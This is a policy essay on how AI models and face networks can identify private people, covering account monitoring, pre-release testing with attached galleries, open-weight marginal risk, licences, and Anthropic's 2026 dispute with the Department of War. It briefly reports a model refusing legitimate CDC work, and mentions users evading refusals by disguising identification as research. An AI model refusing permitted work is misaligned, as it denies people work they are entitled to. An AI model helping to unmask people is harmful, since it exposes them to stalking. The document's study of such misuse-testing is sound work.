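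Most people who want to know who is in a photo have no institution to vouch for them. For them, permission from the person in the picture may be a more useful credential. For example, a blind user's friends could each agree, on their own phones, to let the assistant recognise them, and the assistant would then name only those friends. The friends would need to confirm this themselves, because otherwise a stalker could enrol a picture of the victim and claim to have consent.

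Wybitul acknowledges that credential checks collect personal information and favour people with recognised employers, and that a classifier annoys users when it puts a harmless answer in the wrong category. The checks are also little help against the misuse that Lermen and colleagues describe, because a summary of somebody's posts would fall into the category that needs no credentials.

### Reviewing an account instead of a request

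The host of a model can also wait and look at many requests together, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The filter in the illustration flags a malicious request 19 times as often as a harmless one (95% against 5%). If its mistakes are independent from one request to the next, every additional flag multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by 19:

odds after k flags in a row = (1 / 999) × 19^k

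| Requests in a row that the filter flagged | Chance that the user is malicious |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 4 | 99% |

So a filter that is nearly useless for judging a single request could, in principle, identify malicious accounts after four requests. A company could allow single requests, or refuse only the most sensitive ones, and ban only accounts with a clear pattern. That would spare most of the 49,950 harmless users in the illustration.

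The weak point of counting flags is the assumption that the filter's mistakes are independent. A filter that mistakes a blind user's question for a stalker's will probably make the same mistake every time, and the blind user may ask several times a day. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is malicious, that ten of the other 999 regularly ask who is in their photos, and that the filter flags all of those ten users' requests. However many flags the company waits for, it will then suspect at least ten harmless users for every malicious one, and those harmless users will be the people who depend on the feature most.

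Someone who uses an assistant to follow family life will ask about the same few faces for months, while someone identifying protesters will send a stream of new ones. A reviewer can see this difference only by comparing many requests. To detect it automatically, the company would have to keep a record of the faces in its users' pictures, and so build a gallery of its own. A human reviewer would not need the gallery but would have to look through people's private photographs.

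When a customer sends thousands of similar requests, the host could ask what the work is for, but a stalker may need only one answer. A user can also spread requests over several companies, so that each sees only part of the pattern.

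## What testing a model before release can show

The host of a model can review accounts only once the model has users, so before release the developer has to rely on tests. The simplest tests measure what the model does on its own, but misuse that depends on outside data becomes possible only when somebody connects that data to the model. The face recognition software in Meta's glasses app did not name anyone until its index contained a face, so a test of the software alone would have been a poor guide to what it could do in use.

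### What a test of the model alone can answer

A tester can find out which people a model has memorised by disconnecting it from the web, showing it photographs of people whose names the tester knows, and counting the correct answers. Any correct name must then come from the weights or a lucky guess. The count is a minimum, because a differently worded question might produce more names. A small sample can also miss people the model has memorised. If the model names none of 3,000 private people, it might still be able to name one in 1,000 private people overall, because a model with that rate would name nobody in a sample of 3,000 about 5% of the time. In a country with 60 million adults, one in 1,000 is 60,000 people.

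Testers can also count how often a model refuses to identify people. The count applies only to the wording, language and settings they tried, as GPT-5's uneven refusals showed. Refusals also hide how well a model can identify people, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse.

The useful measurement for a dedicated face network is its accuracy per comparison, which NIST tests on government photographs. The results apply approximately to any gallery with similar pictures.

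Very low error rates are hard to verify. Suppose an operator wants to search 50 million faces and accepts a false alarm in one search out of 1,000. The network then needs a false match rate of one in 50 billion. To be fairly sure of that rate, a tester must see no false matches in about 150 billion comparisons of different people. Comparing every photo with every other, n people give n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

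n ≈ √(2 × 150 billion) ≈ 548,000

The true requirement is higher because comparisons that share a photo are not independent. To show that its network is accurate enough for a national gallery, a company must therefore obtain pictures of more than half a million people. Governments already hold such collections, which is one reason NIST can run these tests and most companies cannot.

### What it leaves out

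Testing a model alone cannot show how many people someone could find with it, because that depends on the gallery or websites attached to it. Nor can it show a user's purpose, since a stalker and a cousin can send the same request.

The test also does not show who is exposed. A gallery of custody photos exposes people the police have arrested, while a gallery scraped from social media exposes people whose friends post pictures. The network's error rates are the same in both cases, but its errors and successes harm different people.

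Testing one model at a time also misses some risks, because people can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

### A test with outside data attached

A fuller test could combine methods that researchers have mostly used separately. The tester would first choose a task that resembles the harm, such as finding a person's name and home town from one street photograph, and define what counts as success. Some of the people photographed should be missing from the data the system searches, so that the test also shows how often the system names someone when it should name no one.

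Next, the tester connects the same model to stand-in galleries of several sizes, for example 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million faces. Consenting volunteers can serve as the people to be found, and computer-generated faces can fill the rest of each gallery. The generated faces may make the task too easy, because real galleries contain siblings, twins and people enrolled under two names.

Tests should also vary the amount of data per person. One old passport photo is harder to match than 20 recent snapshots, and two forum posts reveal less about their author than 200 do.

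The model also needs the tools that a user would give it, such as web search and code execution. A search of the real web would return information about real people, so the tester can build a small, closed imitation of the web, with profile pages, news stories and directories for invented people.

The tester then runs the same task with the best existing tool. For faces, that could be a free face network searching the same gallery. For anonymous writing, it could be a person with an ordinary search engine and a fixed number of hours. The difference in success between the model and the existing tool is the marginal risk. The tester should also record the cost, since more people can afford a cheaper search.

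Finally, the tester plots success against gallery size, with one line for the new model and one for the existing tool. A pass mark would require choosing a single size, and a model that finds too few people to cause concern in one gallery may find many more in a larger one that covers more of the population. Clymer and colleagues use curves in their safety case for a similar reason, plotting how many harmful requests a red team gets answered against the time it spends.

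### One face model with three galleries

The table shows possible results of such a test for one face network, with all numbers invented for illustration. Somebody photographs 10,000 random adults on the streets of a city of a million adults and searches for each of them in three galleries. The album's 30 people and the employer's 20,000 staff all live in the city. The national gallery covers four-fifths of the country's adults. For each gallery, the operator sets the threshold so that one in 1,000 searches for people who are not enrolled wrongly names somebody.

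| | Family album | Employer's staff list | National gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery | 30 | 20,000 | 50 million |
| Pictures of each person | 40 recent snapshots, combined into one entry | One badge photo | One document photo, up to ten years old |
| False match rate required | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 50 billion |
| Share of enrolled people found | 99.9% | 99% | 85% |
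| Passers-by correctly named, of 10,000 | 0.3 | 198 | 6,800 |
| Passers-by not enrolled but wrongly named | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Correctly named with the best free network | 0.3 | 196 | 6,000 |
| What a match adds to the photo | A name the owner typed in | Name and job | Name, address and date of birth |

A regulator who judged the danger of the three uses by the network's accuracy alone would rank them in the wrong order, because the network is most dangerous with the national gallery but most accurate with the album.

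The two rows of correct names show the effects of the gallery and the model separately. Replacing the free network with the new one adds 800 correct names in the national gallery, while replacing the staff list with the national gallery adds about 6,600. The new model adds almost none in the two smaller searches. If a real test gave similar numbers, it would support controls on the national gallery more than limits on the network's release, although naming 800 more people out of 10,000 is still a substantial marginal risk.

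The album would be nearly useless for identifying strangers, since about 97% of the names it returned would be wrong. An employer could misuse even a staff list, which looks harmless next to a national gallery, by photographing a protest outside its own offices, where far more than 2% of the faces would be in the list. The tester's choice of whom to photograph can therefore change the result as much as the choice of gallery, and a test report should state who was photographed.

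For a face network, a tester could calculate much of this table from accuracy measurements and the size of each gallery, without running the searches. This does not work for an agent that searches the web, because the agent chooses which pages to open and makes no fixed number of comparisons. The tester has to run the agent with data attached to learn what it can do.

### What official guidance asks for

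The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed European rules on testing. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to test a model with the tools it will probably have in use, and to try at least as hard as a misuser would to bring out its abilities. They must also consider other software that people may build the model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Such testing comes close to the fuller test described above.

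However, companies have to test this way only for "systemic" risks, and the Code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Surveillance and the identification of private people are not among them, though privacy is on a longer list of examples that companies consider when they look for further risks.

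The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, objected to this arrangement before the Code was final. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the AI Act mentions harm to privacy when it explains systemic risk, but the draft left privacy out of its selected risks. The final version also left it out of the four.

A company could still decide that identification is a systemic risk of its model, and would then have to test for it. Under the Code, such a risk must be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Face matching would probably fail that condition, since small free networks do it better than large general models. Identifying people from their anonymous posts is more likely to meet it, because better models found far more people in the same material. The Code leaves the initial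 decision to the company, which would take on expensive duties if it judged the risk to be systemic.

The Code also applies to few companies. Its drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, whose glasses app contained the face recognition software, is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements in another way.

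*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST, states that "misuse risks are not a function of the model alone". This principle supports testing a model with outside data attached. The draft advises developers to test a model after connecting it to other software, to compare it with tools attackers already have, and to study both the model working alone and people working with it.

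The draft's own scenarios involve weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people who have not consented. The last is a harm to private individuals that depends on facts outside the model, so the institute was willing to include such harms. But the draft covers only models with at least tens of billions of weights. The network that computed embeddings in Meta's app was 96 megabytes, or about 24 million weights at four bytes each, which is hundreds of times too small. The draft says that people can also misuse smaller, specialised models, but leaves those to other guidance.

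The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the centre's work as testing general abilities, cyber, chemical and biological risks, Chinese models, and how well AI agents resist attacks. The list did not include tests of identification. NIST's separate face recognition programme measures accuracy on large galleries of faces but does not test for misuse.

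Other recent guidance concentrates on simpler tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft, open for public comment until 31 March 2026, that covers benchmarks software can run without people. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published advice on running evaluations. The advice leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards and tests of agents with tools, and refers readers to other documents for agents. These limits are reasonable for guidance on benchmarks, but they exclude the methods most useful for measuring identification.

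### What developers test

Developers do test models with tools where they expect catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies, records tests involving cyberattacks and weapons in which developers gave models more computing time to bring out their full ability. The institute campaigns for stricter AI safety rules and measured the companies against the EU Code.

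Developers' tests on personal information have mostly covered which requests a model will answer, as with OpenAI's refusal tests on GPT-4 and the tests on Apertus 1.5.

In February 2025, OpenAI came closer to addressing the problem of outside data in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for deep research, its web-browsing agent. OpenAI warned there that details that reveal little separately can together give a comprehensive picture of someone's life. It wrote new tests on personal data for the agent and added a blocklist.

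Such tests can show that an agent declines to look up a private person's address, but not how many people it could find for a user who got past the refusal or disguised the task as ordinary research. None of these developers published a curve relating the number of people found to the data available.

### Who should run the tests

*AI safety is not a model property* explains why developers may avoid testing the most powerful system they can build around a model. A developer that finds its model writes out dangerous information can train it to stop and avoid bad press. But if the developer finds that the larger system can hack computers, it has no way to prevent that use, and must admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that can do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such a developer is better off not running the test.

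The same reasoning applies to identification. A company that measured how many anonymous users its assistant could unmask would have a damaging number and no good way to lower it. People who make this argument therefore want third parties to lead the testing, and want it to serve as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They think asking whether a model can be misused is pointless, because any model can be.

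They do not assume that outsiders are neutral. They note that much of the early evidence on biological risks came from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations, which give heavily to work on AI risk, and that members of a US House committee had asked how NIST would choose whom to fund. Privacy campaigners who tested identification would have reasons to find alarming results, and companies selling face recognition have reasons to find reassuring ones. Publishing the method and the comparison tool would let others check either group's results.

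Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' terms of service and their enforcement discourage good-faith outside testing, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Asking a chatbot for strangers' addresses, as Futurism's reporters did, could look exactly like the misuse the terms forbid.

The EU Code addresses part of this problem. Companies that sign it must bring in qualified outside evaluators for systemic risks, and must give some of them free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and may normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. But a company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds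 nobody qualified. The company also sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, which allows the conflict of interest that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They understand the model best, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges, and they can test it during training, when it is still easy to change. Giving outsiders a version without safeguards risks a leak. Developers cannot foresee every system that customers will build, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to test a police force's private gallery they have never had access to.

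That last argument supports dividing the work. A developer can measure the curve on stand-in data. An agency that plans to use the model can find its gallery size on the curve, then test with its own photographs and staff. An independent laboratory can repeat both tests. If every developer had to run the same test, companies would have less incentive to avoid finding out, since none would stand out merely for having a result.

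### Testing without harming real people

The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that imitating attackers realistically can be too dangerous or unethical, for instance when it would harm real people. It ranks test tasks by how closely they resemble the misuse. For face identification, the closest task would be to photograph volunteers in the street and look for them with a real search service. Even if every volunteer consents, the search will also return the faces and names of wrong candidates who never agreed to take part.

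A safe proxy is a harmless task that is as difficult as the dangerous one. The MultiPriv tests, for example, use invented people with invented photographs and documents, whom nobody can stalk. But a model's weights contain no information about invented people, so tests that use them will miss an ability like that of Claude Fable 5.2 to recognise authors by their style. Invented people may also lack the outdated addresses and namesakes that misled Grok.

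Testers can also measure a model's ability at a single step of the misuse, such as judging whether two photographs show the same person, or set a task that is easier than the misuse. Failing the easier task is good evidence that a model cannot manage the harder one, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model can. For a weak model, a quick test of this kind may be enough.

Real data gives the most convincing results when testers know the correct answers and the people involved have consented. Volunteers could let a laboratory try to link their anonymous accounts to their names. But volunteers may be less careful about privacy than people with the most to lose, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner, so the results would probably overstate how easily the model finds careful users.

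A strong test also produces a strong identification system. Narayanan and Kapoor note that computer security researchers faced a similar problem and generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have attack tools than for only attackers to have them. The comparison is weaker for identification because a company that learns of a flaw in its software can repair it, while a person who learns that a model can recognise their face or their old posts can do much less. The researchers who unmasked Hacker News users published their results but withheld their matching code, which is probably the better precedent for testers of identification.

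## Rules for releasing a model: open weights, hosted access and contracts

After measuring how many people a model can identify when combined with outside data, a developer has to choose how to release the model. It can publish the weights, keep them on its own servers, or supply the model to selected customers under a contract. A developer can tighten the rules on a hosted model after release, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

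### Subtracting what people can already do

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of a release in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst:

1. describes the threat, including who would attack whom and how;
2. estimates how much of that harm people can already do without the new model;
3. lists the existing defences;
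4. gathers evidence of what the new model adds;
5. asks how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
6. states the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

A comparison of earlier misuse research with these steps found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk of open models. That finding is out of date because models have become far more capable since then, but the steps still work.

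### One more open face model

Suppose a university wants to publish a new face network, and the threat is that someone with a gallery will use it to identify a stranger from a photograph. Good networks are already free. InsightFace, an open research project, publishes trained networks with its code. OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, offers SFace, a network of less than 40 megabytes that correctly judges more than 99% of the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild. In the harder test by Sony and colleagues, a dedicated network already found 98.3% of true matches, so on similar photographs even a perfect new network could add less than two percentage points.

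Existing defences act on the gallery or the searcher, so they would work as well against the new network as against the old ones. Releasing the network therefore adds very little risk, and withholding it would mainly affect researchers and small companies.

This conclusion assumes that the new network is not much better than the free ones, and that misusers can already run the free ones. A network that was much better at recognising faces in blurred or old photographs, or at searching a whole country's faces, would add more risk. Most people cannot run the free networks, so an easy app that connects an old network to a large gallery could add more risk than a better network published as a file.

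Assessing only marginal risk can also miss increases that add up over many releases. Suppose each year's best open network finds two percentage points more of the people in a national gallery than the previous year's. A regulator who compares each network only with its predecessor will approve all of them, and after ten years the share of people found will have risen from, say, 60% to 80%. Also comparing each release with the best open network from a fixed earlier date would show the total increase.

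### An open model that can link scattered writing

The answer can differ for a general model that recognises authors or links anonymous posts to names. Existing open models may be much worse at this than the best hosted ones, and a hosted model has safeguards that a downloaded copy lacks.

Let h be the share of targets that the new model would find, and o the share that the best existing open model finds. Suppose that a hosted model as good as the new one is already on sale, and that its safeguards stop a share s of misusers, who then use the open model instead. Before the release, the average success rate is

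(1 − s) × h + s × o

Afterwards everyone can reach h, so the release adds

s × (h − o)

In Iyyer's test on anonymous conference reviews, the best model named 55% of the authors and the weakest listed model named about 5%. If h and o had those values and the host's safeguards stopped 80% of misusers, publishing the weights would add 40 percentage points. If the safeguards stopped only 10%, it would add 5.

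An awkward consequence of the formula is that a company with poor monitoring can truthfully argue that publishing its model adds little risk. A host can spot thousands of similar requests more easily than a single search, so s and the marginal risk of open weights are probably larger for mass identification than for single searches.

The gap between h and o also closes within months, so a single developer that withholds its weights only delays the harm. The delay is more useful if someone takes precautions in that time, for example if websites limit bulk copying of old posts.

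A regulator would also have to weigh the benefits of open models. People could run one on their own computers to find out how identifiable their posts are, without sending the posts to a company or running into the refusals that hosted models gave in *PriCBMs*.

### Four companies that held face recognition back

Between 2018 and 2022, four large US companies limited their sales of face recognition. None seems to have formally withdrawn its limit by late 2026, but each limit still allowed other uses.

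| Company | What it announced | What it has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2018: no general-purpose face recognition from its cloud business for the time being | Offered approved media companies a tool that recognises celebrities |
| IBM | June 2020: no more general-purpose face recognition products | Won a £54.7 million contract in 2023 for a UK Home Office system that matches fingerprints and faces |
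| Amazon | June 2020: no police use of its Rekognition face matching for a year, extended indefinitely in May 2021 | Allowed searches for missing people; added face recognition to its Ring doorbells in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | June 2020: no sales to US police departments until a national law exists; June 2022: customers must apply for access | In 2024, barred US police departments from using the OpenAI models it hosts for face recognition |

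IBM said the British contract was consistent with its promise because the system could not process video and so could not pick faces out of a crowd. Microsoft's limit was to last until Congress passed a national law, and it remains in place because Congress has not done so.

The limits on police use probably stopped some searches. Microsoft had already turned down a California police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid about $7 a month for Amazon's service. A small department that lost access to such a cheap service might not have bought an expensive replacement.

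But agencies could get face recognition elsewhere. Specialist companies such as IDEMIA and NEC, the supplier for Mobile Fortify, already had much of the government market, and police searches on Clearview AI were rising. The four companies therefore did not control the supply, though this does not establish how many searches police would have made if Amazon and Microsoft had kept selling.

A company can also drop a restriction it set for itself. Axon, the largest US maker of police body cameras, decided in 2019 not to add face recognition after its ethics board advised against it. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watchlist.

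### What a developer can do once misuse begins

The release options differ most in what the developer can find out, and change, after somebody starts to misuse the model.

| Release option | What the developer can find out | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, few conditions | What victims, reporters or researchers discover | Change future versions only |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The same | Also sue a user it can identify |
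| Hosted for anyone, with monitoring | Requests, answers and account history | Close accounts, add filters, change or withdraw the model |
| Hosted for checked customers only | The same, and who the customer is | Also hold a known organisation to its contract |
| Installed in a customer's own systems | Whatever the customer reports | Sue, or refuse to supply the next version |

Checking customers and hosting the model are separate safeguards. A developer that checks a customer thoroughly but installs the model on the customer's computers has less control over how the model is used than a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and lets strangers use it.

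Hosted access gives the developer the most control, but it also lets the developer see users' requests, and customer checks exclude people without institutional backing.

A developer can host a model first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. This leaves the irreversible decision for last, when the developer knows more and other open models may have reduced the marginal risk.

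### Whether people obey licences

InsightFace's code is free for any use, but the project limits its trained networks to non-commercial research and sells separate licences to businesses. SFace uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Neither licence can stop a stalker, because someone who breaks the InsightFace terms in private is very unlikely to be noticed, and SFace's terms do not forbid identifying strangers.

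Evidence from other releases suggests that restrictions are often ignored or lost as people copy and adapt the files:

- Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million pictures of some 100,000 people, for research in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan reported in 2021, after examining nearly 1,000 papers that cited this and two other collections, that researchers went on using copies and adapted versions.
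- In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its language model LLaMA under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download.
- Meta's later terms forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no means of stopping it.
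- James Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to software projects that use those models. In their 2025 study, 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

The last figure covers projects that drop a licence restriction, and such a project may never do what the restriction forbade. The other cases are known because reporters or researchers found them, and nobody counts the users who obey a licence. Large companies have more reason to comply, since they have money to lose in a lawsuit and employees who might report them. A restrictive licence may therefore keep a network out of a well-known company's product but have almost no effect on individuals or foreign armies.

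### Anthropic's contract with the Department of War

A contract with one known customer should be easier to enforce than a licence that applies to everyone. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War tested this in a case where the customer had more power than the supplier.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the defence department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the surveillance ban was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not view the department's prompts, or alter the model or shut it down after delivery. A monitoring program gave prompts risk scores,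 but Anthropic could not read the scores and the program could not block anything.

Safeguards inside the model had caused a different problem at another agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model trained for the general public could not distinguish its staff from other users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

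In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei defended the surveillance limit by arguing that the government may lawfully buy "scattered, individually innocuous data" and have AI assemble it into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent that.

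The department held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military work. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Thayer (2026) defends the principle in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses.

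This objection is strong because voters can replace a government but not the managers of an AI company. But elected officials had written few rules for the disputed practice. In the Axios article *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be making these decisions in a democracy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, disagrees that the rules have a gap and attributes the dispute mostly to personalities and politics.

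The parties did not reach agreement by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February 2026. That day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk. Under one of the laws the department used, the term means a risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. The same day, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

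### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours of the order against Anthropic. It said that it too had red lines. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to enforce them through the wording of the contract and through technical systems it had yet to build. If OpenAI keeps control of those systems, it could have more power over its model than Anthropic had over its installed model.

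The original contract did not explicitly forbid analysing purchased data, according to Axios. OpenAI then amended it to rule out intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", even when it uses commercially bought personal data.

Critics think the contract's wording leaves gaps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to the word "deliberate", because agencies have long described their collection of Americans' communications as incidental to foreign surveillance. Tech Policy Press notes that the contract does not cover the National Security Agency, which ran the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In The Intercept (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests that OpenAI and the department may understand the same terms differently. Outsiders have seen only parts of the contract, so they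 cannot tell whether the critics are right.

Anthropic's terms were also imprecise. A supporter of its lawsuit wrote in Lawfare that the company's red lines "need some refinement". For instance, a ban on "mass" surveillance does not make clear whether an analyst may build profiles of the 5,000 people who attended one protest.

By May 2026 the department had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The department therefore still had capable AI despite Anthropic's refusal, but the refusal made the purchase of personal data a public issue, which OpenAI's amendment addressed directly.

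### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Her ruling cancelled one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The government's earlier appeal against a temporary order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

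An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority considered it reasonable for the department to worry that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The San Francisco court had found that Anthropic had no technical means of shutting down a delivered model. A refusal trained into the weights could still interrupt an operation, but the department can test for refusals before it uses a model.

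On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts, although most of the wider penalties are blocked. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

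The lawsuits concern whether the government may punish a supplier for its terms, and neither will decide whether it may use AI to analyse purchased records of Americans. Lin noted that the department is free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave that practice legal.

### What each view recommends for a release

The three views lead to almost the same advice on an ordinary face network. Its marginal risk is small, so a developer may publish it, but not with a gallery of named people. Supporters of all three can also agree that a developer should test a general model with outside data attached before publishing the weights, and should start with hosted access if the model links people's writing much better than existing open models do. They disagree about how long to withhold the weights and what else the law should require.

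People who want the main safeguards to apply where a model is used would publish its weights unless there is good evidence of a large marginal risk. They would require every company that hosts a model, including an open one, to monitor for misuse, and would set binding rules for organisations such as police forces. The biggest difficulty with this approach is that the most powerful deployers can refuse to be bound. The Department of War, for example, rejected a limit on its conduct and penalised the company that asked for it.

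Supporters of safeguards on data would impose few conditions on releasing models and would instead regulate what people can connect to them. A law requiring a warrant to buy location records would apply no matter which of the eight companies supplied the AI. ACLU and CDT (2026) told the Washington court that agencies hold immense datasets and that existing law does not protect people from AI analysis of them. They said this to support Anthropic's limits, since a contract may be the only limit until legislators act. But a law on data brokers or face galleries would do little to protect people who post anonymously, because their words are already on ordinary websites and perhaps in a model's weights.

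Supporters of safeguards in the model would keep the weights of the most capable models on the developer's servers, filter the training data before any open release, and train models to refuse requests to identify anonymous people. This approach is weaker if people can switch to a different model, as they did when face recognition was limited, so most leading developers would need to adopt the same policy. A few companies would then decide how everyone else may use a general technology, even for lawful purposes.
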